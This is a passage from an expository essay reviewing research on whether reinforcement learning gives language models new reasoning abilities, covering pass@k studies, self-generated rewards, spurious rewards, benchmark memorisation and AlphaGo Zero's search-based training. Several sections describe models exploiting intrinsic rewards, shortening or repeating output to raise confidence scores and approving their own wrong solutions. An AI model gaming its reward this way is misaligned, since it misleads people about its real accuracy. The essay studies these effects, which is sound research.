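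*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines a small Qwen model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. The features that training strengthened most related to step breaks, arithmetic symbols and the markers around answers. Adding those features to the base model's activity raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so short training had mainly taught the model how to present its answers. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which looks like a real improvement in reasoning.

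With a different model, Du and colleagues collected 29 school mathematics problems that the trained model solved but the base model got wrong in its single most likely answer. The base model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, and on average 23.5 percent of its attempts succeeded. These problems were never far beyond the base model's ability, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

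### Evidence that training adds abilities

In *ProRL*, short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from Yue's group. They suspected that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Training keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself, and they updated that copy from time to time so the model could keep changing. They reported that the trained model outperformed its base model across a wide range of k and solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt.

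Other researchers have since tested the released models, with mixed results. Chen Yang (*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, 2026) gave ProRL's model and its base model 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems. The ProRL model was 11.4 points ahead at k = 1 and 2.1 points behind at k = 128. It failed every attempt at 33 problems that the base model solved at least once, so the 2.1-point gap implies that it solved about 11 that the base model did not.

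A later version, trained for 3,000 steps, did better in Shan Yang's study, producing two of the five new physics solutions that held up. Its reach would be 6.7 points, far more than any other model's, if problems that the base model never solved but sometimes left unfinished counted as new. Neither test included logic puzzles, which pre-training text probably covers less well than competition mathematics.

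Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler kind of novelty in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, such as reversing a string or repeating its last letter, so a model could not have seen them in pre-training. They first taught a model to apply each function separately, but it still could not reliably combine them. With outcome feedback, it then learned to apply one function to the result of another, including pairs it had not practised, and this helped with chains of three or more. Training the model to reproduce written solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

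Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) provide the most carefully controlled evidence in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what pre-training had covered. A program generated arithmetic stories, such as ones about animals in zoos, that took a chosen number of operations to solve. Pre-training included only problems with two to ten operations. The models then practised with outcome feedback on problems from one of several difficulty ranges. In the final test, an answer counted as right only if every step was also right.

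On problems with two to ten operations, practice raised pass@1 and left pass@128 unchanged. The base model could already solve nearly all of those problems within 128 attempts. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest reported gain was 42 percent. The benefit disappeared when the practice problems were much too easy or much too hard.

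A second experiment varied how much of the pre-training data consisted of a new kind of story. When these stories made up none of the data or only 0.1 percent, later practice did not teach the model to solve them. When simple two-operation versions made up 1 percent, the model learned through practice to solve stories with up to 20 operations. So the model needed some exposure to the basic elements in pre-training, but not to the long solutions.

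### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the base model had already learned | When a problem counted as beyond it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Large amounts of similar mathematics and code | After up to 1,024 failed attempts | Trained models usually solved fewer problems at large k |
| Shan Yang | The same, plus long reasoning | After eight finished, wrong answers | At most 2.1 points of new problems |
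| Du and colleagues | Large amounts of similar mathematics | After one wrong answer | The base model could solve all 29 |
| Zhang, Neubig and Yue | Only shorter problems | After 128 failed attempts | Large gains on longer problems |

The first important difference between the studies is how much room the base model had to improve. In one of Yue's tests, the base model already solved 96.2 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, so no training could have added more than 3.8 points. Zhang, Neubig and Yue offer this as an explanation for the whole dispute, in which studies of familiar mathematics find sharpening and studies of unfamiliar synthetic tasks find new abilities.

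However, pass@256 can fall even when a model has room to improve. On the harder test that Yue and colleagues used to follow training, the base model failed about 31 percent of the problems in all 256 attempts, yet pass@256 fell during training. The choice of practice problems probably matters here, because a model learns little from problems that it almost always fails or almost always solves. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend practising on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and choosing new ones as it improves.

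The synthetic studies are also limited because their new problems are longer arrangements of steps that the model already knows, and a program can generate as many as training requires at exactly the right difficulty. Research mathematics has no such supply of problems, and a hard problem there may need an idea that isn't a combination of anything in the model's training.

### Weaknesses of the measure

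The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to reach a right answer by luck. Each AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program guessing at random would answer about 64 percent of the problems correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Real models don't guess uniformly, but base models produce a wider range of answers than outcome-trained ones. In one of Chen Yang's experiments, a base model averaged 18.2 different answers per problem in 256 attempts, compared with about four after outcome training. Lucky guesses are therefore likely to raise the base model's score more.

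Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the problems that each model solved least often. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. They also found the same overall pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing therefore seems to explain only a small part of their result.

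Too few attempts cause the opposite error. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has about a two in three chance of failing eight attempts in a row. Even with 256 attempts, the most likely result is no success at all, whether the model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. With 4,096 attempts, the model would have a 98 percent chance of solving the first problem at least once and a 4 percent chance of solving the second.

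The token limit can affect which model scores higher. Chen Yang compared a released model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 31 percent of the base model's answers and 12 percent of the trained model's, and the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 64. At 32,000 tokens, the limit cut off far fewer answers, and the base model overtook the trained one.

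Many published crossings may also be due to chance. Chen Yang retested four of the trained models that Yue's group had used, with a statistical method for comparing whole curves. The base model's curve crossed the trained model's in all four cases, but only one crossing was statistically significant, and only narrowly. It was no longer significant after Yang corrected for the number of comparisons. In a separate test with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two 1.5-billion-parameter models clearly fell behind their base model at large k, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not.

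Chen Yang trained several versions of one small model and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest of 3,000 new problems. The four versions that learned from verdicts fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. These final differences could be due to chance, although one version's switch from ahead to behind was statistically significant. A fifth version learned from worked solutions. Its first-attempt accuracy rose only about half as much as that of the other four, but it never fell behind the base model, and at 4,096 attempts it had solved 24 more problems.

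Training improved the ProRL model's chances on most hard problems, and the losses come from a small minority. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On problems it stopped solving, it usually finished its answer and often repeated the same mistake. Chen Yang gave the model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to nine such problems, and it still reached the right answer only 17 percent of the time. When Yang leaves out the 3 percent of problems that the model stopped solving, it no longer does worse than the base model at large k.

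*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR: Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price* (2026) is about reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify (RLVR). Its theory assumes that many problems share the same strategies, so moving probability towards a strategy that suits most problems can take it away from one that a few problems need. The drop in pass@k may not appear at any k that researchers measure, since one of the 7-billion-parameter models scored higher than its base model at every k up to 128.

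### When a rare success becomes reliable

Even if training only made rare successes common, it might still count as better inference, depending largely on whether anyone can check the answers. With a reliable checker, a user can run the base model 256 times and keep whatever passes, so training mainly saves computation. But if the user can't tell which of the 256 answers is right, the model becomes useful only when a single attempt is likely to succeed, as when training raises its success rate from 2 to 95 percent.

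A model that tries a good method once in fifty attempts, and a bad one otherwise, has a poor inference procedure even though it can use the good method. Training it to choose the good method improves the procedure. LEX improved in the same way when it learned which operations to try first. This is a smaller achievement than finding a method new to the learner, as the third child did with column addition, but it is more than memorising answers.

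Gains in reliability on each step also compound over a solution. If training raises a model's success on each step from 50 to 95 percent, its chance of completing a ten-step solution rises from about 0.1 to 60 percent. For a solution with 100 steps, the chance rises from about 1 in 10³⁰ to 1 in 170. The trained model can now solve a problem that the base model would not have solved in any feasible number of attempts, even though it hasn't learned a new kind of step. This may partly explain why practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations helped Zhang, Neubig and Yue's models on problems with 20.

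Whether an ability is new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Sharpening on short problems can produce what looks like a new ability on long ones, and a test with only short problems won't show it.

### Results that no teacher had

People had already solved nearly every problem in these tests, so a model could have learned relevant methods from their solutions. Open research problems avoid part of this difficulty. One example is 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". There are 2ⁿ ways to set n variables to true or false, so trying them all quickly becomes impossible as n grows. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no algorithm could avoid this exponential growth, because the hardest cases take at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c greater than zero.

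In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this hypothesis. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI's refutation included a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

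Claude could not have memorised this algorithm or copied it from a more capable teacher, because nobody had published one. Existing research may even have suggested that no such algorithm existed, since many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed this. The discovery is therefore good evidence that an AI system can reach a conclusion that none of its teachers had reached.

It is much weaker evidence about how the system gained that ability. Pre-training text contains decades of human work on 3-SAT and related problems, and the algorithm may combine ideas from many authors, much as the chess models combined the moves of many players. Training with verdicts may have taught Claude new methods, or made it use rare ones more reliably. The system may also have made a very large number of attempts and discarded the failures, in which case the search partly explains the result.

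To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the base model and versions trained in different ways, giving each the same problem, number of attempts and means of checking them. They would also need more than one open problem. Researchers cannot tell from a single discovery whether the system would succeed in every run or in one run out of a thousand.

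## Feedback the system gives itself

Outcome feedback needs something outside the learner to check its answers, such as reference answers, tests or a proof checker. For many questions no such checker exists, so the learner has to train on intrinsic rewards, which it computes from its own output. A learner with only intrinsic rewards still gets its pre-training, practice problems and training algorithm from outside, but it gets no reference answers or judgments of its work. Many researchers use "self-improvement" more loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), allows teacher models and outside verifiers as long as the process runs automatically.

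### Confidence and agreement

A confidence reward is high when the model gave a high probability to the tokens it wrote. One version averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question, y is the response and |y| is its length in tokens. A response whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a reward of −0.34. If all three had a probability of 0.9, the reward is −0.11.

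An agreement reward compares several responses to the same question. The model answers N times, and

r(x, y) = 1 if y gives the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) work out where training on such rewards leads in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Suppose a model answers "17 × 24" with 408 with probability 0.40, 398 with probability 0.35 and 418 with probability 0.25. Training raises the expected reward but also penalises the model for moving away from its previous version, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best compromise multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1 and an agreement reward, the most common answer is multiplied by about 2.72 in every round:

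| Round | 408 | 398 | 418 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The right answer is 408, so training raises accuracy from 40 to 99 percent. But if the model had initially assigned a probability of 0.40 to 398 and 0.35 to 408, the same training would have cut its accuracy from 35 percent to less than 1 percent.

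He and colleagues prove that the probability of the most common answer approaches 1 if that answer stays the same throughout and every step makes it more likely. Real training moves only part of the way in each step, and it has to identify the most common answer from samples. With 64 samples, 408 would be the most common answer only about two-thirds of the time, and with 1,000 samples about 97 percent of the time. An unlucky early vote can therefore push the model towards 398.

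Confidence rewards also concentrate probability, but they can favour a different answer from agreement rewards. Suppose the model reaches 408 by ten different workings, each with a probability of 0.04, and reaches 398 by a single working with a probability of 0.35. An agreement reward favours 408, because the ten workings add up to 0.40, while a confidence reward based on the probability of the whole response favours 398.

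### What sharpening can achieve

A model that trains on its own preferences gets no new facts, since computing on its own output adds no information in Shannon's sense. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain that it may still improve because a model can easily compute the probability of any given response, but finding its most likely response can be very hard.

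Suppose a model starts its response with "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4. After "A", it has three equally likely continuations. After "B", one continuation has probability 0.9. Picking the most likely token at each step produces a response that starts with "A" and has probability 0.2, but the most likely response starts with "B" and has probability 0.36.

Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the base model's most likely response, for all but a share ε of questions. Once that response has a probability above one half, picking the likeliest token at each step is certain to find it. Their simplest method samples N responses to each question, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to reproduce it. The cost depends on how rarely the base model writes its most likely response y\*:

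C = E[1 / π(y\* | x)].

If y\* always has a probability of 0.01, C is 100, and the model needs 100 samples on average to produce it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to

C log|Π| / ε²,

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. The simple method needs about that many. C can be enormous for long responses. If y\* has 1,000 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the model writes y\* about once in 23,000 attempts. The requirement is weaker if a nearly most likely response is good enough, and some kinds of model have a structure that lets reinforcement learning avoid the dependence on C.

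The proof for the simple method assumes that the network can represent the pattern of selected responses. It guarantees only that the model will learn to give its likeliest response, which may be wrong. Huang and colleagues ran separate experiments to test whether likely responses tend to be right. Right responses generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. Every general-purpose model they tested did better on at least one task when they picked the most probable of up to 50 responses than when they picked the likeliest token at each step. On other tasks, extra samples made the results worse. Short responses tend to have high probabilities, so the selection sometimes favoured responses that left out the working.

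They then trained two models on the selected responses. Compared with its original token-by-token answers, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy improved by 19 percent on competition mathematics and 12 percent on logic questions, but by less than 2 percent on school mathematics. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

Inference improves here the way Samuel's checkers program improved by storing the results of its searches. The base model could already find the better response by writing 50 and comparing them. After training, it can write a similar response in one try, which frees the computation the other 49 would have used. The aim is to match what the model could already achieve by choosing among its own samples. The method replaces only separate attempts, so a model that needs a long chain of reasoning will still need it after training.

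### Why the gains turn into losses

The theory suggests that accuracy should rise and then level off, but in experiments it often falls. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with an agreement reward. At first, the model did as well as or better than one trained with the true answers. As training continued, the reward kept rising while accuracy on three mathematics tests fell, because the model agreed with itself more often but increasingly on wrong answers.

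They tried five intrinsic rewards and tuned four settings, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable one they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | Accuracy declined gradually |
| How far each token's probabilities are from equal | Accuracy declined gradually |
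| Probability of the whole response | Responses became too short |
| Confidence averaged over tokens (two versions) | Responses became repetitive |

The last two rows follow from the formulas. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so a short response has an advantage. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but a model can raise the average by repeating a phrase, because each repetition is easier to predict.

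He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train the model separately on each of 25 problems. The model's answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, training made the model more likely to give the answer it already tended to give.

The number of practice problems also mattered. Over 600 training steps, models that practised on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those that practised on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues suspect that a model can become certain about a few dozen answers without changing much else. Practising on 32 problems moved the model's output only about half as far from the base model's as practising on 512 did. Intrinsic rewards are therefore safer when a user wants to adapt the model to a small set of questions just before it answers them.

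How long a model trained before collapsing depended largely on how often its confident answers were right at the start. With an agreement reward, a Llama base model collapsed within 40 steps and a Qwen base model within 200, while a Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions did not collapse during the run. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest using a short run with intrinsic rewards to choose a base model. This test requires true answers, because they define collapse by comparing the model's rewards with the true ones, although they describe it as needing none.

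Self-training can collapse even with an outside checker. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems, using a program to grade its solutions as right or wrong. In one run, accuracy rose from 25 to 81 percent in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Accuracy also rose and fell repeatedly when Lin ran sequences of ten shorter training periods with several random starts and two model sizes. Switching to GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average final score from 11.8 to 20.7 percent, but accuracy still fell about 17 points from its peak within each period. Without GRPO, stopping each period soon after the point where the previous one had peaked gave a score of 22.2 percent.

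Lin's results mean a collapse doesn't by itself prove the reward was at fault, since reinforcement learning can also damage a model by pushing it too far towards a few successful patterns. He and colleagues' comparison is more informative about intrinsic rewards because they trained the same model with true answers and it did not collapse in the same way.

### Gains from random rewards

In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 practice problems for which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong. Training made the model more certain of those wrong answers, yet its scores on two separate mathematics tests improved. The gain may therefore have little to do with the reward.

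In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

A random reward should not improve a model on average, because training strengthens a right answer as often as it weakens it. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations for why Qwen improves anyway. GRPO's limit on how far a batch can shift the model may favour responses that are already likely, which for Qwen include reasoning in the form of computer code. The model may have seen the test problems in pre-training. Or it may already be strong enough at mathematics that almost any training brings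 out its ability.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorised benchmark problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly from the partial text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. In one case, a related Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which was about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. On a set of problems released after the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none word for word and answered 2 percent correctly.

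Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on them. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that memorised problems explain the gains on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that meaningless rewards shift the model towards retrieving stored answers.

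Memorization may not fully explain Qwen's apparent gain. Part of it came from an unfairly low starting score, because the base model does worse on questions in chat format. Without that format, it scored near the level it later reached through training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes how sensitive these models are to prompt wording. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), rewards for format and length alone raised scores even on tests that Qwen was unlikely to have seen, and they still worked without GRPO's limit on each batch. These rewards carry information about what a good response looks like, but not about which answer is right.

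*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that gave OLMo-2 random strings of tokens instead of problems, and rewarded it at random. The model's accuracy after training depended strongly on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction may have prompted useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

A test of intrinsic rewards therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards, much as a drug trial needs a placebo. Researchers also need to use problems newer than the model's pre-training text, test more than one model family, and measure the base model's starting score with the prompt that suits it best. These precautions matter for the early gains that He and colleagues found, because one of their tests came from the American Mathematics Competitions. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B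 could complete 42 percent of a set of problems from those competitions. He and colleagues used a later Qwen model, which may have memorised some of them too.

### When a model judges better than it answers

Instead of rewarding confidence or agreement, a developer can ask the model whether its own response is right. This helps only if its judgement adds something to its ability to answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure the difference in *Mind the Gap*. A model writes many responses and judges each one, and the generation-verification gap is

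gap = accuracy of the responses it keeps − accuracy of all its responses.

Suppose 40 of a model's 100 responses are right. If the model approves 30 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, 30 of the 45 it keeps are right. That is 67 percent, a gap of 27 points over the original 40 percent. If it instead approves three-quarters of both the right and the wrong responses, 30 of the 75 it keeps are right. That is still 40 percent, so the gap is zero and training on the approved responses would be pointless.

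Song and colleagues tested models from several families on mathematics problems. The smallest models solved some of the problems, but their gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of asking for a judgement. With the more stable ways of asking, larger models removed a greater share of their own errors, and this share grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training.

The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, where a 7-billion-parameter model answered 29 percent correctly, no model's gap reached one point. A model that doesn't know who won a race usually can't tell whether its guess is right either. Checking a filled sudoku grid takes far less work than filling it, but this only helps a model that can carry out the check. On four-by-four puzzles, three Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer had practically no gap. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only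 8.8 percent, but the responses it approved were 17 points more accurate than that.

The trivia result seems to conflict with later work on how models learn facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could recognise a fact as true before they could produce it. This difference usually disappeared once both abilities were strong, and never appeared when a model had seen too little about the fact. It is also easier for a model to recognise a fact stated by someone else than to catch its own mistake, because the wrong answers it gives are the ones it rates as plausible. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct, so a model in that state would approve its own outdated answers.

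He and colleagues also tried self-judgement as a reward, using the arithmetic game Countdown. Two small Qwen models wrote solutions and then judged whether each one worked. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate, as the model found solutions that it wrongly approved. Accuracy then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the game. Self-judgement worked much better than a confidence reward. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two prompts that asked it to judge. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, rising from about 60 to over 80 percent.

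He and colleagues class this reward as external because the rules of arithmetic determine which solutions are right. During training, though, a model applied those rules and could make mistakes. Its judgement still has an advantage over confidence because it requires a separate calculation, which can contradict the model's first answer. One arithmetic game is weak evidence that the method would keep working in other subjects, especially where checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding it.

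### Approaching a ceiling

Repeating the process doesn't help for long. Song and colleagues had models judge their own responses, train on the approved ones and repeat. The gap in quality between the approved responses and all responses fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, in large models as well as small ones. Some of the first round's improvement came from putting answers in the required format. The models also began to fail on problems that they had previously solved only occasionally, perhaps because they rejected correct answers that they rarely gave.

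Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe this slowdown with a pair of equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. Let Uₛ be the model's uncertainty about a response it writes, and Uᵥ its uncertainty about the best response it can select from several. Lower values are better. The difference between them drives both down:

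dUₛ/dt = −α(k(Uₛ − Uᵥ) − b),

dUᵥ/dt = −β(k(Uₛ − Uᵥ) − b),

where t is training time, α is larger than β, and k and b are constants. (This β is unrelated to the penalty described earlier.) The difference shrinks exponentially towards b/k, so both uncertainties approach fixed limits.

For example, let Uₛ start at 10 and Uᵥ at 6, with α = 0.3, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0. The difference of 4 halves about every 3.5 units of time. Both uncertainties approach 4, so the solver improves by 6 and the verifier by 2. If Uᵥ had started at 8 instead, both would have approached 7, so starting with a less uncertain verifier leads to a better final model.

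Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten rounds of self-training. For Phi-4-mini, the curves explained more than 90 percent of the variation in uncertainty. The model's accuracy on its practice problems rose from 30 to 45 percent on competition mathematics and from 73 to 89 percent on school mathematics. Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected responses with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. This added 1.2 points on the competition problems for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B, but hardly helped on school mathematics. It made little difference whether the outside responses came early or late.

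The good fit gives the theory only limited support, since many processes that level off look roughly exponential. Uncertainty also isn't the same as error. The selection favours responses the model is least uncertain about, so Uᵥ would usually be lower than Uₛ even if the model were a poor judge. The equations also assume that both abilities improve, so they can't produce the later collapse that He and colleagues observed.

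### Logic puzzles without an answer key

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model loses without true verdicts. It used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Bob would be a knight. But then Bob's statement would be true, which would make Ann a knight, a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. Each extra person doubles the number of possibilities, from 4 for two people to 256 for eight. A program can generate new puzzles with known solutions, which makes memorised answers unlikely.

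The model received only the puzzles. It wrote several solutions, judged each one several times and set aside those on which its verdicts were too divided. Training then made the approved solutions more likely than the rejected ones. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in percent:

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
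| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Own verdicts, on 2–3 people | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Own verdicts, on 2–3 and then 4–5 people | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| True verdicts, on 2–3 and then 4–5 people | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

Training on the model's own verdicts produced more than half the gain that training on true ones did. The model's accuracy on the largest puzzles doubled, but it still failed four out of five of them. Further rounds of self-training brought smaller and smaller gains. When Qi and colleagues followed one round of the model's own verdicts with one round of true verdicts, accuracy reached 53.2 percent, so the model could still learn a good deal from true verdicts that it had not learned from its own.

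The model also revised solutions it judged wrong, and training favoured the revisions it approved over the versions it had rejected. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model to 42.2 percent. A 12-billion-parameter model improved from 47.5 to 52.8 percent, close to the 53.6 percent it reached with true verdicts. However, the 53.6 percent came from a single round of true verdicts, and the 4-billion-parameter model gained considerably more from a second stage. A 1-billion-parameter model stayed at 7.8 percent.

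The smaller models often changed right solutions into wrong ones. Revision helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right. If revision fixes a quarter of the 40 wrong answers but spoils a fifth of the 60 right ones, the model gains 10 and loses 12, which leaves it with 58. The more often a model is right at first, the more reliably it must leave right answers unchanged for revision to help.

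Even where the model improved, it seems to have solved the same puzzles more consistently rather than learned to solve new ones. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed.

Training on 20,000 more varied questions, some of which asked for proofs or scientific explanations, helped much less. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on problems that involve tables, and lost 0.2 on school mathematics. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one. They could not confirm this, because many of the questions had no answer that a program could check.

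## Search as a substitute for a better teacher

A model that trains on its own verdicts stops improving once it judges answers little better than it writes them. A developer can widen that gap by letting the model spend far more computation on a problem than it normally would, and then training it to give the result straight away:

1. A fast network makes a first guess.
2. A slower process uses the same network many times to look ahead, and finds a better answer.
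3. Training moves the network's first guess towards that answer.
4. The improved network guides the next search, and the process repeats.

Search can replace a more capable teacher, although it uses only the learner and extra computing time. An early example is Samuel's checkers program, which learned from its own look-ahead.

### A search over three moves

Suppose a network has to choose among three moves in a board game. Before any search, it assigns prior probabilities of 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C. Search would show that A wins 45 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 70 percent, so the network favours the wrong move.

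The Go program AlphaGo Zero explores such choices with Monte Carlo tree search, which treats the possible continuations as a branching tree and follows one path on each try. It picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N),

where Q is the move's average result so far (0 if the search hasn't tried it), P is its prior probability, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total number of tries. The constant c controls how much the search explores. With c = 1, and assuming for simplicity that each move gives the same result every time, 20 tries turn out as follows:

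| Move | Prior probability | Chance of winning found by looking ahead | Tries out of 20 | New target | Probability after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The first ten tries go to A and B because the network rates C so low. The second term of the formula keeps growing for a move that hasn't been tried, so the search tries C on the eleventh, finds that C works well and stays with it. With 100 tries, C would get about three-quarters.

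The network is trained to match each move's share of the search's tries. The last column shows the result of one step of size 1 towards this target, using the same gradient as when a teacher supplies the response. A player who picked moves according to the prior probabilities would win 45.5 percent of the time. Picking them in proportion to the search's tries raises this to 56 percent, and the network alone reaches about 48 percent after one training step.

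### AlphaGo Zero

The original AlphaGo learned first from the moves of human experts, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It started with random weights and played against itself, running 1,600 search simulations for each move (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

The network has two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate v of who will win. During a search, it estimates the value of each new position and the search averages these estimates to get Q. After the game, training reduces the loss

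(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, π is the share of the search's tries that each move received, and p is the network's probability for that move. The second term makes the network imitate the search. The first ties its judgement to real results, which keeps the network and the search from merely agreeing with each other, a danger that Samuel had noticed in his own program.

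After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it against earlier programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | No | 3,055 |
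| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | No | 5,185 |

Without search, the network played the move it rated most probable, yet its rating was close to that of AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors. Training had therefore stored much of what earlier programs needed search to find. Search still added 2,130 Elo points. The Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program, although ratings are unreliable over such a large gap. After 40 days, search still produced much better play than the network alone, so it could still serve as the network's teacher.

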